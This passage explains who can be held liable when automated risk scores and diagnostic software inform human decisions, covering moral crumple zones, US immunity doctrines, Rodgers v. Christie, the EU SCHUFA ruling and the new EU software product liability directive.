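Because a person makes the final decision, everyone else responsible for the tool can blame that person. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls a human in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, stresses that AI systems have no agency. A court can't hold the software responsible, so a victim has to sue a person or an organisation.

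In the United States, the decision-maker is often hard to sue. Judges have almost complete immunity for their rulings, and police officers have qualified immunity. When an officer violates someone's rights, the city is liable only if the victim shows that a city policy or custom, such as a known practice of making arrests on unchecked matches, caused the violation. Hospitals face more liability, since they are usually liable for their employees' negligence and can be negligent themselves in choosing or maintaining a tool.

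The maker of a tool can escape liability even when the decision-maker who used it is immune from suit. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment after her son was killed by a man whom a New Jersey court had released. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a "product" under the state's product liability law, so she could not sue over a defect in it. Medical software is easier to treat as a product, but its maker can still argue that the doctor should have caught the error.

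European courts have been less willing to treat a decision as human just because a person nominally makes it. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided whom to lend to. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned data protection and credit, and police and criminal courts follow separate rules. But the same reasoning would fit a judge who nearly always follows a score, and under it, evidence of how much someone actually relied on a score is legally important.

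A new EU directive also extends product liability to software. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, and the maker cannot reduce its liability merely because someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. The directive applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not help people harmed by the versions that hospitals already use.
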